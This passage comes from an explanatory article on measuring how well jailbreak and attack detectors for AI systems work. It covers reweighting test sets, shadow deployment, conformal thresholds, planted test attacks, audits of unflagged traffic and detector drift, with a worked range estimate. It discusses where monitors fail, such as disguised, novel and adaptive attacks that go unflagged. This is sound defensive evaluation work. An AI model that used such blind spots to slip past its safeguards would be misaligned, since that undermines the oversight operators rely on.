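However, a failed campaign can be strong evidence that a detector is strong if the attackers are good enough. Suppose a campaign would beat a weak detector 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the detector is strong by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if its prompts would beat the weak detector 0.1% of the time and the strong one 0.05% of the time. But if the campaign would beat the strong detector 85% of the time instead of 10%, one failure raises the odds by only half.

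Testers can measure the first of these rates by having the attackers try a detector known to be weak. Without this comparison, a failed campaign may only show that the attackers weren't very good.

### Reweighting by attack type

Adding more attacks reduces sampling error but doesn't make the test more like real use. Kaur also measured the distances between AdvBench, HarmBench and the same user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Depending on the measure, the two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart and 0.014 to 0.020 from the user queries. Because they are about as far from each other as from ordinary use, averaging them is no substitute for knowing what users send. Kaur notes that these distances don't show how far either benchmark is from real attacks, because the queries are ordinary use.

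An operator who knows the real mix of attack types can reweight the test results to match it, as in the earlier example where a 91.5% detection rate became 70.5%. But the reweighted figure is less precise. Suppose the test in that example had 900 templated attacks and 100 paraphrased ones. If the attacks are independent, the margin of error on the original score is 1.7 percentage points. After reweighting, the 100 paraphrased attacks make up 70% of the weight, and the margin grows to 6.7 points.

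The effective sample size for weighted data is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attack $i$. Each templated attack has a weight of 1/3 (30% of real attacks divided by 90% of test attacks), and each paraphrased one has a weight of 7. The formula gives 200, so reweighting costs as much precision as throwing away four fifths of the test.

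An attack type with no test examples has no results to reweight. If 10% of real attacks are multi-turn, unfolding over several messages, and the test has only single prompts, the 70.5% applies only to the other 90%. The overall detection rate could be anywhere from 63.5%, if the detector misses every multi-turn attack, to 73.5%, if it catches them all. Narrowing this range requires testing the detector on multi-turn attacks.

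### Reweighting by density ratio

When attacks don't fall into neat types, a statistician can give each one its own weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common attacks like $x$ are in deployment, and $q(x)$ is how common they are in the test. Nobody knows either quantity for free text, but a common way to estimate their ratio is to train a classifier to tell test attacks from real ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a test attack a 20% chance of being real, that attack's weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

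The method assumes that only the inputs have changed. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines this as the output's distribution staying the same for any given input. A fixed detector meets this condition if $x$ is the detector's full input. In practice, $x$ is usually a summary, such as a vector representing the prompt's meaning, and two attacks with similar summaries may not be equally easy to catch.

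Weights can also become extreme. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, of which 990 have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50.5. The ten make up about half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 39. If the detector catches 940 of the 990 and nine of the ten, the estimated detection rate is 92%. If it catches only seven of the ten, the estimate falls to 82%, so two attacks change the result by ten points. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that even a single example can dominate a weighted analysis.

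The usual remedy is to shrink large weights, but this brings back some of the original bias. Capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to 284. If the detector caught seven of the ten, it would also raise the estimate from 82% to 91%, because the attacks that matter most in deployment would count for much less. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a gentler method that raises every weight to a power, and notes that the best power depends on unknown features of the problem.

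Weights for prompts are likely to be extreme. Fomin's classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. A classifier that separated synthetic from real attacks that well would give most test attacks a weight near zero.

An operator needs a representative sample of real attacks to estimate the density-ratio weights, and can usually run the detector on that sample directly, which is simpler. The weights are mainly useful when the operator can't do this, for example because the detector reads a model's activations and the operator kept only summaries of past prompts.

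### Silent running

An operator can measure how many sessions a detector would flag by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything. This is called silent running or shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version of Anthropic's classifiers this way from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and measured a 0.05% flag rate.

Their results for earlier versions show why the check is worthwhile. They had set the thresholds of two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat's public conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both caused fewer refusals than planned, but their flag rates, which were equal on public chats, differed by almost a factor of two in use.

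Silent running can also expose a fault that would have annoyed users every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. The monitor treated repeated text as a warning sign, and on its first day of silent running it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days.

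Those 26 days provide little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a fabrication, since there may have been none to catch. In general, running a monitor silently gives a good estimate of the flag rate and, if people review the flags, of precision. It doesn't reveal the detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unflagged. Attackers also have no reason to change their methods while the monitor blocks nothing.

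### Resetting the threshold

Silent running provides local traffic that an operator can use to choose a new threshold. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested a way of doing this with a guarantee. They compare each new message with $n$ messages known to be harmless and calculate

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless messages scoring at least as high as } x}{n+1}.$$

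The detector flags the message if $p(x)$ is no higher than the target false positive rate. With 2,000 harmless messages and a target of 1%, it flags a message only if 19 or fewer of those scored at least as high. If future harmless messages come from the same distribution as the 2,000, the expected false positive rate is at most 1%.

Bista and colleagues tried this on public email collections, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring each message for signs of phishing or spam. A threshold chosen in the ordinary way on validation emails, also with a 1% target, flagged 4.0% of harmless mail. The new method reduced this to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps. With GPT-4o, which gave ten, the detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, a level Bista and colleagues considered too low to deploy.

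The guarantee covers only false positives, so an operator who moves the threshold has to measure detection again. The guarantee also fails if harmless traffic changes. When the researchers set a different detector's threshold on Enron emails and applied it to harmless mail from another collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. The threshold will also be too low if an operator builds the harmless set only from messages that an older detector passed, because these tend to have lower scores than harmless messages in general.

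### Planted test attacks

Operators can measure detection in live use by inserting their own attacks into real sessions. Airports have done this with baggage screening for many years. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags, then record whether the security officer notices them.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether airport security officers' hit rates on projected threat images predict their results in covert tests. It used 1.2 million projected images from 728 officers at a European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. An officer whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. That corresponds to catching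 about 85% of the items instead of the covert-test average of 79%.

Tests of AI safeguards mostly lack this kind of evidence, which compares a constructed test with a separately measured outcome. The evidence is still limited, because the covert tests were staged too. The study also shows only that planted images help identify the better officers, not that an officer who detects 90% of planted images will detect 90% of real weapons.

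The planted images also became less informative as officers got better at spotting them. In the first half-year, a reasonably reliable score took about 93 images per officer. By the eighth half-year, when the average hit rate had risen, it took 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the hit rate approaches 90%.

Realism was also a problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 such images. About 34% showed an artifact, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share varied with the background, from 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray to 8% for those projected onto bags.

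For AI systems, planted attacks also test everything around the detector. For example, the software may fail to send long documents to the detector, or an alert may go to an inbox that nobody reads. A detector tested alone would get a good score in both cases. Operators should plant the attacks in copies of real sessions or in accounts they control, so that a missed attack can't harm a customer. If the detector catches all of 300 independent planted attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't cover methods the operator hasn't thought to plant.

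### Auditing unflagged traffic

Of these checks, only reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can find attacks nobody anticipated, but the earlier calculation showed that the sample usually has to be very large. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) proposes dividing traffic into groups, reading more of the cases where errors seem likely, and weighting the results to compensate. Under mild conditions, combining groups with unequal sampling is more accurate than using either alone. The gain may disappear if the guess about where errors are likely is badly wrong, which could happen with well-disguised attacks.

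A language model can label far more sessions than people can, but its mistakes then need correcting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula,

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f},$$

where $f$ is the labelling model's false positive rate and $r$ is its detection rate. Suppose the model labels 0.19% of unflagged sessions as attacks, with $f$ at 0.1% and $r$ at 90%. The corrected rate is 0.10%, so slightly more than half of the apparent attacks were false alarms. If $f$ were really 0.15%, the corrected rate would be only 0.04%. The operator therefore has to know $f$ very precisely, which takes thousands of sessions checked by people.

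The value of $r$ affects the calculation less. But if the labelling model tends to miss the same disguised attacks as the detector, the corrected rate will be too low.

### Repeating the test

Any estimate goes out of date as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless chats from early 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

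The speed of this decline depends on how Piet and colleagues built the data. They sampled about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, using users' votes to choose popular or fast-rising ones, rather than capturing them from real use. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The study is good evidence that popular jailbreaks change within months, but weaker evidence of how fast a detector's miss rate would rise today.

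An operator can't rely on the block rate to reveal new attacks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that a new attack that slips past the classifier looks like ordinary traffic and leaves the number of blocks unchanged. Sandoval and Topcu trained a second model to estimate, from the classifier's internal state, whether each decision was wrong, and set an alarm to go off when decisions looked more likely to be wrong. In simulations with ten kinds of harmful content that the second model had not seen, the alarm went off every time, but typically only once the new content made up 11.5% of traffic. Few services will ever receive attacks at that rate, so this kind of alarm is more likely to detect a large volume of attacks than a few skilled attackers.

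Repeating the test with recent attacks is therefore still necessary. The old attacks should stay in as a separate set, since otherwise it would be unclear whether a change in the score came from the detector or from the new attacks.

### From 95% in the test to a range in use

Suppose a company wants to put a jailbreak detector on its customer-service chatbot. It runs the detector on 1,000 synthetic attacks, made from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and the detector catches 950. It catches 784 of the 800 attacks that state their aim openly (98%) and 166 of the 200 that disguise it (83%).

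The table below adds one assumption at a time. Each row includes the assumptions above it, except where it replaces one.

| Assumption | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Real attacks resemble the test attacks, which are independent | 94–96% |
| Outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1 | 93–97% |
| Between 30% and 60% of real attacks are disguised | 83–97% |
| Detection is 1 to 25 points lower on attacks from a new source | 58–96% |
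| Up to 10% of attacks are of a kind missing from the test | 52–96% |
| Up to 10% of attacks come from people who adapt and always succeed | 47–96% |

The first two rows account only for sampling error. In the third row, the company reweights the results using its own incident records, which suggest that disguised attacks are more common than in the test, where they make up 20% of attacks. The reweighted rate is 93.5% if 30% of attacks are disguised and 89.0% if 60% are. The sampling error is larger than before because the disguised attacks come from only eight templates.

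The allowance of 1 to 25 points is the weakest step in the estimate. It comes from Fomin's comparison of one detector's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across six datasets. Accuracy also counts false alarms. Unfamiliar datasets also differ in their mix of attacks, so the allowance partly repeats the adjustment in the third row.

For attacks missing from the test, the low end assumes the detector catches none and the high end assumes it catches all. The last row assumes adaptive attackers always succeed, which is only slightly harsher than the results Nasr and colleagues obtained against most of the text detectors they attacked. The 10% shares in these two rows are guesses, so a company with no evidence for them should try larger values.

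The calculation also assumes that the test labels are correct, that the company did not tune the detector on the test attacks, and that the company will use the same threshold in deployment. It further assumes that the mix of attacks will stay within the stated limits until the next test.

Under these assumptions, the detector should catch between 47% and 96% of attacks. The low end requires every assumption to turn out badly at once, so this range isn't a 95% confidence interval. But a company that can tolerate missing at most 10% of attacks should not approve the detector on this evidence, even though it missed only 5% in the test.

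The allowance for new sources widens the range in the table more than any other assumption, so it is the most useful one to measure next. If the company obtained a large set of attacks from an unrelated supplier and found that detection fell by 5 points, it could replace the allowance with that figure, and the final range would narrow to 63–92%.

An audit like the larger one described earlier, which gave an interval of 68% to 89% for one month's traffic, could replace most of the assumptions. For that month, the company would no longer have to guess the mix of attacks, the effect of new sources or the share of adaptive attackers. It would still depend on the reviewers recognising attacks.
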